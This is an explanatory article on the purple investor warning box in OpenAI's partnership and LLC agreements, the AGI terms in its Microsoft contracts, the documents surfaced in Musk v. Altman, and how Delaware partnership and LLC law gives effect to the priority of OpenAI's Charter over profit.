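# Investor warnings and AGI provisions in the OpenAI LP operating agreement

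## The company, its agreements and where the warnings appear

OpenAI, the American artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity. When it needed more money than donors would give, it set up OpenAI LP, a for-profit arm that the charity controlled and in which investors could buy a stake. The papers investors received opened with a purple warning box in which OpenAI advised them to view their money as something like a donation, cautioned that the business might never make a profit, and placed its mission above their returns. OpenAI also left it to the charity's board to decide when the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most paid work better than people can.

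The warnings and the AGI terms were mostly in different contracts. The warnings appeared in documents that investors and employees signed. The best-known AGI terms took effect through OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft, which first invested in 2019 and whose rights to OpenAI's technology came to depend on whether AGI had arrived. The two are easy to confuse, partly because OpenAI once described both on the same web page, and partly because much of the paperwork stayed private until *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit by co-founder Elon Musk that went to trial in spring 2026.

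### From charity to partnership

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Musk launched OpenAI in December 2015 as OpenAI, Inc., a Delaware nonprofit corporation. It was incorporated on December 8, according to OpenAI (2025) in its court answer to Musk's complaint. The answer's account of who wanted what is partisan, but OpenAI had little reason to misstate when its own companies were formed. A nonprofit of this kind has no shareholders, so people can give it money but can't buy a share of its future income. Musk gave $38 million, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

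That became a problem as costs rose. OpenAI's researchers were training software to play the video game Dota and found that the more computing power they used, the better it played, and they saw no limit to the improvement. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever came to think that building AGI would cost about $10 billion. By OpenAI's account, the founders agreed in 2017 that they needed a for-profit entity of some kind, then fell out over Musk's demand to control it. Musk left the board in February 2018.

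Two months later OpenAI issued its Charter, dated April 9, 2018. The Charter is a short public statement of the principles by which OpenAI pursues its mission, with headings such as "long-term safety" and "technical leadership." It is not a charter in the sense American lawyers often use, the certificate that creates a corporation. The mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and in the Charter OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Because the definition is economic, a system could meet it without thinking as people do, and a system that beat every human at chess could still fail it. The definition includes no test and no provision for who applies it, so anyone who bases a legal right on it also has to settle who decides whether a system qualifies.

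On August 31, 2018, Altman emailed Musk a term sheet, a summary of proposed investment terms, for a new limited partnership. The term sheet already had the warning box at the top. OpenAI confirms that the partnership was formed on September 19, at first under the name SummerSafe, L.P. The public first heard about it on March 11, 2019, when OpenAI (2019) announced "OpenAI LP" and described it as a "capped-profit" company, a hybrid of a for-profit and a nonprofit. Most of the staff, around 100 people, already worked for the new entity.

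### The partners and their agreement

A limited partnership has two kinds of partner. A general partner runs the business and is liable for its debts. Limited partners have a financial interest but don't run the business, and they can usually lose no more than they put in. Investment funds often take this form because it lets a manager raise money from other people and keep control of decisions.

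In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI said the nonprofit was the general partner and the investors and employees were the limited partners. The first investors included Khosla Ventures, a venture capital firm, and the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder, who also sat on the nonprofit's board. A company named OpenAI GP, L.L.C. was formed on the same day as the partnership, and "GP" presumably stands for general partner, so the nonprofit may have exercised its control through that company. Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, covered the recorded deposition of a witness, Robert Wu, about the 2018 agreement that set up the partnership. The nonprofit's board approved that agreement, and the nonprofit contributed assets in exchange for a limited partner interest and a "residual interest."

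OpenAI capped the payout to each limited partner. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment. Any returns beyond the caps belonged to the nonprofit as its residual interest.

The partnership agreement, the contract among the partners, governed OpenAI LP. People often call it the "operating agreement," a name that strictly belongs to limited liability companies. A partnership agreement sets out who makes decisions, how the business pays out money, what duties the general partner owes the other partners and, usually, how its terms can be changed. A partner who thinks another has broken the agreement can sue.

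A press release or a web page is not a contract among the partners, and the company can rewrite it without asking them, although an opponent in court may still use it as evidence of what the company promised. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI called itself "legally and personally" committed to the mission but reserved the freedom to update the structure as the world changed. The legal commitment had to come from another document, and OpenAI wrote that every investor and employee signed an agreement that the partnership's obligation to the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. That rule is the Charter priority. The Charter did not bind investors by itself, but they agreed to put it ahead of profit when they signed.

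OpenAI also described safeguards for the nonprofit's board. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the partnership at one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts. It is unclear from the announcement whether these rules were in the partnership agreement or the nonprofit's bylaws. The difference matters because limited partners are parties to the agreement but would not normally be parties to the bylaws.

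### OpenAI Global, LLC

On January 23, 2023, OpenAI converted the partnership into a limited liability company, OpenAI OpCo, LLC, which remained the same legal entity. The owners of a limited liability company are called "members," and they may appoint a manager to run it. Ithildin's *Musk v Altman*, an unsigned online digest of the court filings, reports that the investors' interests moved to a different entity, OpenAI Global, LLC, which OpenAI had formed on December 28, 2022.

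According to Ithildin, OpenAI Global had two members: Microsoft and a holding company called OAI Corporation. OpenAI Holdings, LLC sat above OAI Corporation, and its members included Aestas, LLC, the vehicle for employees' interests. The digest is a secondary source, but its account fits the formation dates that OpenAI admitted in court. If Microsoft was a member of OpenAI Global, it was a party to the agreement containing the boxed notice, as well as to the separate contracts containing the AGI terms.

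This arrangement ended on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, replaced the limited liability company. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' interests against a stated public benefit. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which the state and the nonprofit concluded on October 27, provides for the nonprofit to keep control.

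### Which papers carry which terms

The term sheet is the earliest known document containing the warning. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists it twice among the trial exhibits, in batches from April 30 and May 1, 2026, because the same email was entered as two exhibits. The Verge's *Did Musk even read the OpenAI term sheet?* (2026) reported that Musk admitted in court to not having read all four pages. A term sheet is normally a proposal, and nothing in the trial coverage suggests that anyone signed this one. It is good evidence of what OpenAI meant to tell investors in August 2018, but the signed partnership papers are the ones that show what investors accepted in 2019.

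The complete text of these agreements does not appear to be public. OpenAI published images of two extracts with its 2019 announcement, one of the purple box and one of a provision that kept the nonprofit in control. The 2018 partnership agreement became evidence at the trial, but the reporting on it covers little beyond the board's approval and the exchange of assets for interests.

Ithildin reports that each of Microsoft's investments in OpenAI, in July 2019, 2021 and 2023, came with a "joint development and collaboration agreement." The 36-page 2019 contract became public as an exhibit during the trial. Lopatto and Field quote its definition of AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work." This is the Charter's definition in the singular, which OpenAI had written as part of a statement of purpose and which was now a term in a commercial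 contract that gave Microsoft rights.

The public knows the later contracts mainly through the two companies' own summaries. OpenAI stated in its court answer that a January 2023 agreement licensed its "pre-AGI" technology to Microsoft. In October 2025 OpenAI published a list of revised terms, several of which depend on AGI, and the software developer Simon Willison has set passages from that and later announcements side by side. Such summaries show what the parties wanted known, but they are a poor guide to exact conditions and exceptions.

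Two company agreements from 2023 contain the notice. The OpenAI Global agreement has not surfaced in full, but its notice has been quoted publicly, for instance in a comment on the forum site GreaterWrong titled *Investing in OpenAI Global, LLC is a high-risk investment*, the notice's opening words. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC*, dated April 10, 2023, is the contract for the employees' vehicle, and more of it is available. The writer Gwern Branwen hosts a partial copy with the cover, some ten pages from the middle, and the signature page. A shorter version of the notice fills part of the cover. Like the OpenAI Global notice, it ends by referring to Section 6.4 for details, but the copy lacks that section.

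No employee's own signature appears on the signature page. Altman signed it three times as chief executive of OpenAI GP, L.L.C., once for the company as manager and twice for it as attorney-in-fact, meaning as an agent with power to sign for the members. Employees presumably granted that power in another document when they received their units, which would bind them just as well. A person could therefore be a party to the agreement without personally signing the document that contains the warning.

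An earlier version of OpenAI's web page *Our structure* included the boxed notice and an explanation of who decides when AGI has been reached. The current version describes the 2025 arrangement and omits both. The page was not a contract, so removing them changed no agreement, but for years it was where most outsiders learned of the terms.

| Document | What it carries | Who signed | Public text |
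|---|---|---|---|
| Term sheet, August 2018 | Boxed notice, Charter priority | No known signatures; Altman emailed it to Musk | Yes, through trial exhibits in 2026 |
| OpenAI LP partnership papers, 2018–2019 | Boxed notice, Charter priority, nonprofit control; AGI terms unknown | Investors and employees, by OpenAI's account | Two extracts, which OpenAI published in March 2019 |
| Microsoft contract, 2019 | AGI definition and related rights | OpenAI and Microsoft | Yes, through a trial exhibit in 2026 |
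| Later Microsoft contracts | AGI-dependent rights | OpenAI and Microsoft | Mainly the companies' summaries |
| OpenAI Global, LLC agreement, 2023 | Boxed notice | Signature page not public; members were Microsoft and OAI Corporation | The notice, through quotation |
| Aestas, LLC agreement, April 2023 | Shorter boxed notice | Altman, for the manager and on behalf of the members | In part, through a copy online |
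| "Our structure" web page | Formerly the notice and the board's AGI role; now neither | Nobody | Yes, on OpenAI's website |

### Did the partnership agreement have AGI terms of its own?

The public record does not settle whether the operating agreement gives anyone the power to declare that AGI has arrived, or changes payouts if it does. The term sheet's notice includes a remark that money may play an uncertain role in a "post-AGI world," and the Aestas cover mentions AGI in stating the mission, but neither passage grants that power or changes a payout. OpenAI's 2019 announcement covers control, conflicts of interest and the caps in some detail but does not mention an AGI determination. Neither do the public pages of the Aestas agreement, which deal mostly with transfers and vesting.

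Musk's lawyers claimed in their complaint that the Microsoft license gave OpenAI's board the task of determining AGI. OpenAI denied that paragraph as written and admitted only to the January 2023 license of pre-AGI technology. Its response was too general to show which part of the paragraph it disputed.

There is also a practical reason to expect the trigger in the license. Microsoft's license covered technology only up to AGI, so it had to define where that coverage ended. A limited partner's return stopped at a cap, which the parties could set without reference to AGI. It is therefore plausible that the partnership agreement contained no AGI determination, but this inference rests on fragments, and the full text could show it to be wrong.

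## What the boxed notice says, line by line

The fullest public version of the notice comes from the agreement for OpenAI Global, LLC. It has about 150 words in eight sentences. The first three are between asterisks and cover the investor's money. The next four cover the company's purpose and how it may use its income, and the last refers readers to Section 6.4 for details.

Some sentences in the notice are predictions, and an investor gives up nothing by signing them. One is advice, which the investor can ignore. Others are terms, which can take away claims the investor would otherwise have had. The notice is therefore partly a binding contract and partly an eccentric disclaimer, but it is easy to mistake the whole for one or the other because OpenAI put all the sentences in one box in much the same tone.

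### High risk and possible loss

OpenAI first calls the investment "high-risk," then says investors "could lose their capital contribution and not see any return." A capital contribution is the money or property a person puts into a business in exchange for a stake. Losing it is worse than merely seeing no return, because an investor who gets back exactly what they put in has seen no return.

Both sentences are cautious predictions, since OpenAI gives no odds and names no cause. They don't cancel any payment the agreement promises. If the company owed an investor a payout, it couldn't refuse to pay just because it had called the investment risky.

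Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, summarized the disclaimer more bluntly in an interview for *What OpenAI Really Wants*, a WIRED feature by Steven Levy (2023): "you, as an investor, stand to lose all your money." He added, "We are not here to make your return."

### "In the spirit of a donation"

OpenAI next suggests that it "would be wise to view" any investment "in the spirit of a donation." This is advice about the investor's attitude and doesn't change the terms of the investment. A donor gives up the money and any claim on what it earns, whereas an OpenAI investor kept a stake and could collect on it up to the cap, which for the first round was 100 times the investment. Musk's $38 million to the nonprofit was a donation and gave him no such right.

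In 2024, the German technology site heise online reported on the notice as it then appeared on OpenAI's website. Its headline, *Investments are donations*, took the advice more literally. The rest of the notice counts against that reading. Further down, OpenAI reserves the right to reinvest its cash "without any obligation to the Members," which it would not need to do if the members had already given their money away.

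The advice is more useful to someone deciding how much to invest. People mostly donate what they can do without, so an investor who followed OpenAI's suggestion would not invest money they needed for a house or a pension. A venture capital fund would find the suggestion awkward because it invests other people's money, and those people expect a return.

### Money after AGI

In the second half of the donation sentence, OpenAI asks investors to understand that it may be hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world." OpenAI doesn't explain this in the notice, but the Charter's definition of AGI suggests a reason. If machines could do most economically valuable work better than people, wages, prices and the value of owning a company might all change greatly. A fixed dollar payout could then be worth far more or far less than an investor had planned for.

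OpenAI said only that the role of money after AGI might be "difficult to know," a claim that is hard to dispute. It did not predict that money would become worthless. The sentence doesn't stop a payment or change anyone's share, so it is not a contractual term.

The notice warns investors that they could lose their contribution, but that sentence gives no reason. The remark about money belongs to the separate advice on donations. heise online therefore misreads the notice when it says OpenAI gave uncertainty about money, rather than the possibility of failure or no profit, as the reason investors might not get their money back. A few lines later, OpenAI also states that the company "may never make a profit." An investor could therefore end up with little or nothing because the business failed, because OpenAI spent the money on its mission, or because OpenAI succeeded so well that the payout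 no longer bought much.

Altman seems to have thought about his own stake in a related way. In the August 2018 email that carried the term sheet, which The Verge quotes, he told Musk that his "current thought" was to take no equity. He said he might want some if it appeared that OpenAI was going to build "something valuable" but not AGI. His reasons for taking none were that he wasn't doing it for the money and liked the idea of having no conflicts of interest, so the email doesn't show that he expected money to lose its meaning.

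### The mission, the Charter and profit

The fourth sentence describes the company, which "exists to advance" the nonprofit's mission. The wording of that mission differs slightly from the Charter's. The Charter aims to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and the notice adds that the AGI should be "safe" and should be developed. An investor could not demand anything under this statement of purpose, but it would help a judge decide what the parties meant by the rest.

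The next line puts the company's duty to the mission and the Charter's principles ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit." If OpenAI has to choose between the mission and making money, it may choose the mission. The investor has agreed to this in advance, which makes it a contract term, although its force depends on Delaware law as well as the wording.

In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI gave an example of how the priority could reduce investors' returns. It said that if a competitive race made it hard to put safety first, it was willing to merge with another organization that shared its values, "even if it means reduced or zero payouts to investors." By contrast, an investor in an ordinary company would expect the managers to get the best available price in a merger.

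In the notice, OpenAI ranks the mission above an obligation to *generate* a profit, which is different from an obligation to make a payout that is already due. The version OpenAI announced in 2019 is broader, since it puts an investor's existing stake at risk as well as future profit. This difference would matter a great deal to an investor disputing a withheld payout, who would have to check the body of the agreement to see whether the mission also takes priority over payouts already due.

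The next sentence contains a prediction, that the company "may never make a profit", and a contractual term, that it is "under no obligation to do so". The term denies investors a complaint they might otherwise try to bring, that the managers had neglected to run the business for profit. OpenAI has already put its mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit, which is odd if it has no such obligation. But if a court found one elsewhere in the agreement, OpenAI could still argue that the mission took priority over it.

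OpenAI then says it is free to reinvest "any or all" of the company's cash flow in research and development and related expenses. Cash flow is the money moving through a business, so this applies whether or not the company is profitable. This line may cost investors more than any other in the box, because a very profitable OpenAI could pay them nothing for as long as it had research to fund, and AI research can use a great deal of money. Investors' returns were capped, and the notice sets no minimum return or payment date.

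OpenAI may reinvest everything but doesn't promise to, although heise online reported that all the money would go into research. The permission also covers only research, development and "related expenses." That last phrase can be read broadly, but it would be a stretch to apply it to, say, a special payment to one favored investor.

### Whose interests the directors serve

The 2018 term sheet also has a line that is missing from the later notices. As The Verge quotes it, the fiduciary duties of the nonprofit's directors "flow exclusively to the Nonprofit, not to the Limited Partners." A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully in the interest of those whose affairs one manages. A charity's directors owe the charity this duty in any case, so the line matters because, on this wording, they owed no such duty to the limited partners whose money they controlled.

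This would have become a contractual term once the parties signed an agreement containing it. It concerns the members of the nonprofit's board and doesn't settle what the general partner, a separate legal entity, owed to the limited partners. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI wrote that OpenAI LP's "primary fiduciary obligation" was to advance the aims of the Charter. That wording places the duty on the partnership, and "primary", unlike "exclusively", leaves room for lesser duties to other people. The two texts are compatible, but a lawyer for the investors would much rather rely on the announcement.

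### How the versions differ

The Verge reports that the term sheet's lines on risk, loss and donation were inside the purple box. It does not make clear whether the lines on profit, reinvestment and directors' duties were also there or further down the four-page document, which also covers planned revenue, possible ways to sell the technology and future fundraising. The table compares only the wording of the lines.

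| Part of the text | Term sheet, August 2018 | OpenAI Global, LLC notice | Aestas, LLC cover, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk, possible loss | Yes | Yes | No |
| Donation, and money after AGI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Purpose is the nonprofit's mission | Not in the published extracts | Yes | Yes |
| Whose duty to the mission comes first | "Our duty" | The company's | The company's |
| No obligation to make a profit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
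| Whose cash OpenAI may reinvest | "Our cash flow" | The company's | OpenAI Global's or Aestas's |
| Who has no claim if it does | Limited partners | Members | Members |
| Directors' duties run only to the nonprofit | Yes | No | No |
| Reference to Section 6.4 | Not in the published extracts | Yes | Yes |

The term sheet uses "we" and "our" throughout, which is friendly but imprecise, because "we" could mean the nonprofit, the new partnership or both. The later notices use "the Company," which in a contract has to mean one particular entity.

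The purple box from 2019, which OpenAI published as an image, comes between the two. The caption explains who the general and limited partners were, so both terms presumably appear in the box. If so, OpenAI had already replaced "we" with a partnership's formal roles, and it had to change the names again when the investors' interests moved to a limited liability company.

The OpenAI Global text can't predate the end of 2022, when OpenAI formed that company. Not For Private Gain (2025), a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware from critics of OpenAI's restructuring, including former employee Page Hedley, quotes the text's sentence on the Charter's priority from OpenAI's structure page as updated on June 28, 2023. The letter attributes the sentence to the operating agreement. It also quotes OpenAI as saying that the "primacy of the mission above all" was part of an agreement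 that bound every investor and employee. OpenAI was thus presenting the priority as a contract term.

The largest change is in the Aestas agreement, the contract for employees' interests. OpenAI left the warnings about risk and loss off its cover, along with the whole donation sentence, including the remark about money after AGI. This is probably because employees mostly earned their units by working, not by investing cash, and it would have been strange to ask them to think of part of their pay as a donation to their employer. Under the default schedule, a quarter of an employee's interest vested, or became theirs to keep, after one year, and the rest vested monthly over the next three years.

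OpenAI kept the sentences that work as contract terms and widened one of them, so that employees accepted the reinvestment of OpenAI Global's cash as well as Aestas's. A right to reinvest only Aestas's cash would have covered very little, because money from the business had to pass up through several companies before it reached Aestas, the employees' vehicle.

Employees also faced risks that the cover doesn't mention. Under Section 7 of the agreement, OpenAI could require people to withdraw as members once they stopped working for it. Departing members then had 60 days to sign a general release giving up legal claims against the company and the other members. Those who didn't sign lost all their units, including vested ones. The company could still buy out those who signed, at fair market value, whenever it chose.

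A member needed the company's consent to transfer an interest, and for organized sales the manager decided how many units people could sell, at what price and to whom. That control mattered more because OpenAI could reinvest all its cash, so selling was the realistic way to turn units into money. The boxed notice described the company's duty to humanity but did not mention the 60-day deadline.

### Which lines are ordinary

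OpenAI was selling its interests in a private placement, which is a sale of securities to selected buyers without registering the offer with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Documents for such sales normally carry a legend, a block of standard text about the resulting restrictions. The Aestas cover has one in capital letters directly under OpenAI's own notice, so the two are easy to compare.

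OpenAI states in the legend that neither the SEC nor any state or foreign regulator has approved or disapproved the agreement or the interests. The interests are unregistered, and the company has no obligation to register them later. Holders may not sell or pledge them in the United States without registration or a lawyer's opinion that registration isn't required, and Section 7 adds further limits. Almost any private company could use this language, which doesn't mention the purpose of the business.

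OpenAI still enforces this ordinary part. On a web page about unauthorized sales of its equity, OpenAI warns that transfers may violate securities law and that it won't recognize a sale that gets around its restrictions. It says a stake sold that way would have "no economic value" to the buyer.

The notice's opening lines on risk are ordinary too. Gracia Group's *OpenAI*, a listing for a $5 million deal in OpenAI shares through a special purpose vehicle (a company that exists to hold an investment), has a typical warning. It describes the securities as "speculative," with "a high degree of risk," and advises that buyers should be able to withstand losing the entire investment and have little need to get their money out quickly. The listing doesn't compare the purchase to charity, but in practice its advice comes close to OpenAI's advice about donations, since both mean that people should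 put in only what they can afford to lose.

The reinvestment warning is partly standard. Young companies routinely tell investors to expect no dividends because the money will go into growth, and shareholders usually accept this because they expect growth to make their shares more valuable. That reasoning doesn't apply to OpenAI, because its research serves the mission first and investors' returns are capped.

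The remaining lines are unusual. An ordinary risk warning tells investors that the company may not make a profit, but its managers are still expected to try. OpenAI's investors agreed that the managers didn't have to try, and that a set of principles in a public document would take precedence over the investors' interests. The notice also includes a remark about the future of money, which has no equivalent in standard warnings.

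Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's family office, received the term sheet on the day Altman sent it. In his reply, one of the trial exhibits The Verge lists, he wrote that it looked like a "Pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure." He doubted that anyone could present it as a noble cause when its investors would be so focused on their returns. Birchall was judging the structure as a whole, and he had a point, since the partnership took in capital and could pay out a great deal of it. The unusual terms limited what investors could demand without reducing the returns they could hope for.

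### Levy's clause about life after AGI

Nothing in the notice changes anyone's rights when AGI arrives, but a clause elsewhere may have done so. Levy reported that a clause "somewhere in the restructuring documents" said that if OpenAI created AGI, "all financial arrangements will be reconsidered." He insisted that Lightcap's remark about the role of money after AGI was not a joke, because OpenAI's plan "really does include a reset."

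If the clause existed, it would have mattered far more to investors than the sentence about money. But Levy paraphrased it, using the words "to the effect that," and didn't name the document or give a section number. The published parts of the investor papers contain nothing like it.

The report has at least three possible explanations. Levy may have learned of a real provision in the partnership agreement, perhaps in the section on payouts. He may have been describing the contracts with Microsoft, in which rights to the technology did depend on AGI. Some of his own reporting supports this, since he returned to the clause when discussing Microsoft and quoted its chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying that at that point "all bets are off." Or someone at OpenAI may have overstated the notice's sentence about money when describing it to him.

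A real provision is plausible, partly because Levy reports in the same article that OpenAI's leaders thought a company successful enough to reach its profit cap would probably have reached AGI as well. On that view, the largest payouts would come due at about the time when money's role had become unclear, and a careful drafter might well want a way to reopen the arrangements. *Not For Private Gain* lists a related commitment, that AGI would belong exclusively to the nonprofit once OpenAI created it. However, the letter doesn't trace that commitment to the operating agreement, and ownership of the technology is a separate matter from what investors receive.

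Even a genuine clause might have done less than "reset" suggests, because reconsidering an arrangement doesn't guarantee changing it. The effect would have depended on who had to approve a change. The nonprofit could have cut investors' returns after AGI if it had the power to change the payouts alone, but the clause would have guaranteed only a discussion if every investor had to agree.

The signed partnership agreement would settle the matter, but it is not among the exhibits that The Verge lists up to May 1, 2026. Levy's paraphrase is therefore the main evidence that OpenAI's investor papers had their own AGI clause, but it isn't enough to establish what any investor agreed to.

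## How Delaware law gives effect to Charter priority

OpenAI's investors agreed that the company's duty to its mission and the Charter came ahead of any obligation to make a profit. Whether a court would hold them to that depended largely on the company's legal form. OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, and its successors were limited liability companies (LLCs). Delaware law lets the owners of both rewrite the duties their managers owe them. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, by contrast, stockholders could probably have sued directors who openly put humanity's interests ahead of theirs.

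### Duties when the agreement is silent

People who run a business with other people's money normally owe those people fiduciary duties of care and loyalty. The duty of loyalty bars managers from favoring themselves or an outsider. Mondaq's *Duties of Partners in Delaware Partnerships* explains that in a limited partnership the general partner owes these duties and must manage the business in the interests of the partnership and its limited partners.

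LLC managers are in much the same position. Where the LLC statute is silent, section 18-1104 applies the general "rules of law and equity relating to fiduciary duties" (reproduced in Counsel Stack, *Cases not provided for in this chapter*, 2026). The legislature confirmed in 2013 that these rules cover LLC managers, after the Delaware Supreme Court had questioned whether managers owed such duties.

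These defaults would have suited OpenAI badly. The nonprofit ran the business through its wholly owned subsidiary, OpenAI GP. If OpenAI GP had owed the limited partners full loyalty, they could have challenged a decision to hold back a product for humanity's sake at their expense. Yet the nonprofit's directors might have owed the charity a duty to make that decision.

### What the statutes let the parties change

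Section 17-1101 of Title 6 of the Delaware Code, which covers partnership agreements, has a stated policy of giving "maximum effect to the principle of freedom of contract" (reproduced in LegalFix's *Construction and application of chapter and partnership agreement*, 2019). Subsection (d) lets an agreement expand, restrict or eliminate a partner's duties, including fiduciary duties. Section 18-1101 (reproduced by FindLaw, 2026) has the same rule for LLCs in almost the same words, so OpenAI's conversion from a partnership to an LLC in 2023 made little difference here.

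The notice refers to "the Company's duty to this mission," so OpenAI evidently did not mean to abolish all duties. Doing so would have freed the managers from their duties to investors without obliging them to pursue the mission. To put the mission first, OpenAI had to reduce the managers' duties to investors and add a duty to the mission, and the statutes allow both changes.

The parties can also limit liability without removing a duty. If the agreement removes only liability, a manager who violates the duty has still broken the agreement but doesn't have to pay damages. The same conduct would not be a breach if the agreement had removed the duty.

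The statutes also provide that a manager who relies in good faith on the agreement's terms is not liable for breach of fiduciary duty, unless the agreement says otherwise. This defense would help OpenAI's managers if a judge later decided that they had owed investors more than they thought, but it would not cover a claim for breach of contract.

Delaware reads an implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing into every contract. An agreement cannot eliminate this covenant or excuse anyone from liability for violating it in bad faith. An investor who has waived every fiduciary duty can therefore still rely on the written contract and the implied covenant.

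### Why a corporation is different

The usual example of the stricter rule for corporations is *eBay v. Newmark*, a September 2010 decision of the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's main court for business disputes. The case concerned craigslist, a classified advertising website that lets people post most notices for free. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster controlled the company, and eBay had bought 28.4% of it in 2004.

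When eBay launched a competing site, Newmark and Buckmaster adopted a "poison pill," a plan that dilutes the holding of anyone who buys more than a set share of the stock. They argued that it would protect craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths, when eBay might buy shares from their heirs. The court found instead that they had acted to punish eBay for competing, and it canceled the plan.

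The court also rejected the argument in principle. It wrote that craigslist's corporate form was not appropriate for pursuing purely philanthropic ends when other stockholders wanted a return, and that directors of a for-profit corporation have to promote its value for stockholders.

The ruling leaves corporations more freedom than that line suggests. The court accepted that directors may give to charity or pay generous wages if they can rationally connect the decision to stockholder value. It also let craigslist keep its staggered board, whose directors come up for election in different years, even though staggering the elections left eBay unable to elect a director by itself. Directors get into legal trouble when they admit that they aren't trying to make the company more valuable for its owners. OpenAI came close to that admission in the warning it printed in a purple box at the top of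 its investor documents.

The important difference is that OpenAI's investors had signed those papers, whereas eBay had never agreed to put craigslist's public service ahead of its own return. The court observed that nobody would have objected if Newmark and Buckmaster had been the only stockholders affected.

eBay won on fiduciary duty alone. It never claimed that craigslist had broken their contracts or the implied covenant, which puzzled the judge. If OpenAI's agreement validly replaced the managers' duties to investors, an investor could have brought only the claims eBay left out, for breach of contract or of the implied covenant.

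### The cover page and Section 6.4

A notice on the cover is part of the document the parties sign, so a judge wouldn't ignore it. But drafters usually put terms meant to change legal duties in a numbered section, and OpenAI refers readers to Section 6.4 for "additional details."

Section 7.9(a) of the partnership agreement of Regency, a natural gas company, is an example of an operative section. Justice Collins Seitz of the Delaware Supreme Court quotes it in *Dieckman v. Regency GP LP*, a ruling on a disputed merger (Seitz, 2017). The section applies when the general partner has a conflict of interest. It lists four ways to resolve the conflict, such as a vote of the outside investors, and provides that a decision reached in one of those ways does not breach the agreement or "any duty stated or implied by law or equity."

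That section specifies who may act, what they must do and what the legal effect will be, while OpenAI's notice establishes only that the Charter takes priority over profit. The notice doesn't mention fiduciary duties, and Delaware judges generally want clear language before finding that an agreement has removed them. An investor could accept that the managers needn't pursue profit and still argue that they owed investors honesty, or couldn't steer business to companies of their own.

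Judges read a contract as a whole, so how much the notice adds depends on Section 6.4, which isn't public. If the section sets out the priority in full, the notice summarizes a strong term. If the section is narrower than the notice, for instance by permitting reinvestment but keeping the managers' ordinary duties in place, a judge would probably follow the section, because specific terms normally prevail over general ones.

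The warning on the agreement's cover would matter most if Section 6.4 were ambiguous. Seitz cites an earlier Delaware decision that resolves ambiguities against the drafter, to protect people who join a business later and "must rely on the face of the operating agreement." That rule would ordinarily favor OpenAI's employees and investors. But because the warning was on the face of this agreement, someone who joined Aestas, the employees' company, in 2023 could hardly claim to have expected profit to come first.

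The public pages of the Aestas agreement also suggest that Section 6.4 specifies how much discretion the managers had. OpenAI chose such wording carefully elsewhere in the document. It could refuse a member's request to withdraw in its "sole and absolute discretion," but it could expel a member as harmful to the company only if it reached that view "in good faith." In some other cases, its discretion had to be "reasonable." A board with sole discretion over what the mission required would be much harder to challenge than one that had to be reasonable.

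### What the implied covenant rescues

Judges use the implied covenant to supply a term that the parties would obviously have agreed on if they had thought about it, not to require managers to be fair in general. According to Farrell Fritz's *Will Someone Please Re-Name the Implied Covenant of Good Faith*, an investor has to prove a specific implied obligation, a breach of it, and resulting damage. The investor must also show that the other side acted arbitrarily or unreasonably and so took away something the investor reasonably expected from the deal.

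In April 2010, the Delaware Supreme Court ruled three to two in *Nemec v. Shrader* against the plaintiffs, two retired officers of the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. The firm had bought back their shares shortly before a lucrative sale, and about $60 million was at stake. The court ruled against them because the company's stock plan expressly authorized the timing and price of the purchase, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *The Implied Covenant of Good Faith and Fair Dealing* (2010). In a passage quoted in a 2015 case, *Nationwide Emerging Managers, LLC*, the majority wrote that people may enter "good and bad contracts, the law enforces both."

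Former OpenAI employees had reason to worry about that ruling. If the company used its right to buy them out at fair market value a month before their units doubled in price, they would have the same complaint as the Booz Allen officers and would probably lose, as the officers did, unless OpenAI had manipulated the valuation.

*Dieckman* reached the opposite result. Regency's general partner wanted to merge the partnership with a business under the same ultimate ownership. The general partner had no fiduciary duties to investors, but it could protect the deal from a lawsuit by getting approval from either an independent committee or the outside investors. It sought both.

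The investor who sued, Adrian Dieckman, alleged that one of the committee's two members had begun reviewing the deal while still a director of an affiliated company. The director resigned from that company's board, joined the committee two days later, and rejoined the board when the merger closed. Before the vote, the general partner sent investors a 165-page document that called the committee independent, and they approved the merger.

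A lower court dismissed the case because the partnership agreement required only that investors receive the merger agreement or a summary of it. The Supreme Court reversed in January 2017. It agreed that the implied covenant couldn't add to those disclosure requirements, but held that a general partner who seeks investors' approval must not mislead them to get it. The court thought this too obvious to need writing down. It was ruling on whether the case could proceed, so it assumed that Dieckman's allegations were true.

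The litigation over Boardwalk, a pipeline partnership, is more complicated. In 2018 Boardwalk's controlling owner, Loews Corporation, had the general partner use a contractual right to buy out the public investors. The right depended on getting a suitable legal opinion. In 2021 the Court of Chancery held that the opinion rested on counterfactual assumptions and that the lawyers had not given it in good faith. The court awarded the investors almost $700 million, according to the Florida Bar Business Law Section's *The Latest Bandera Decision* (2026).

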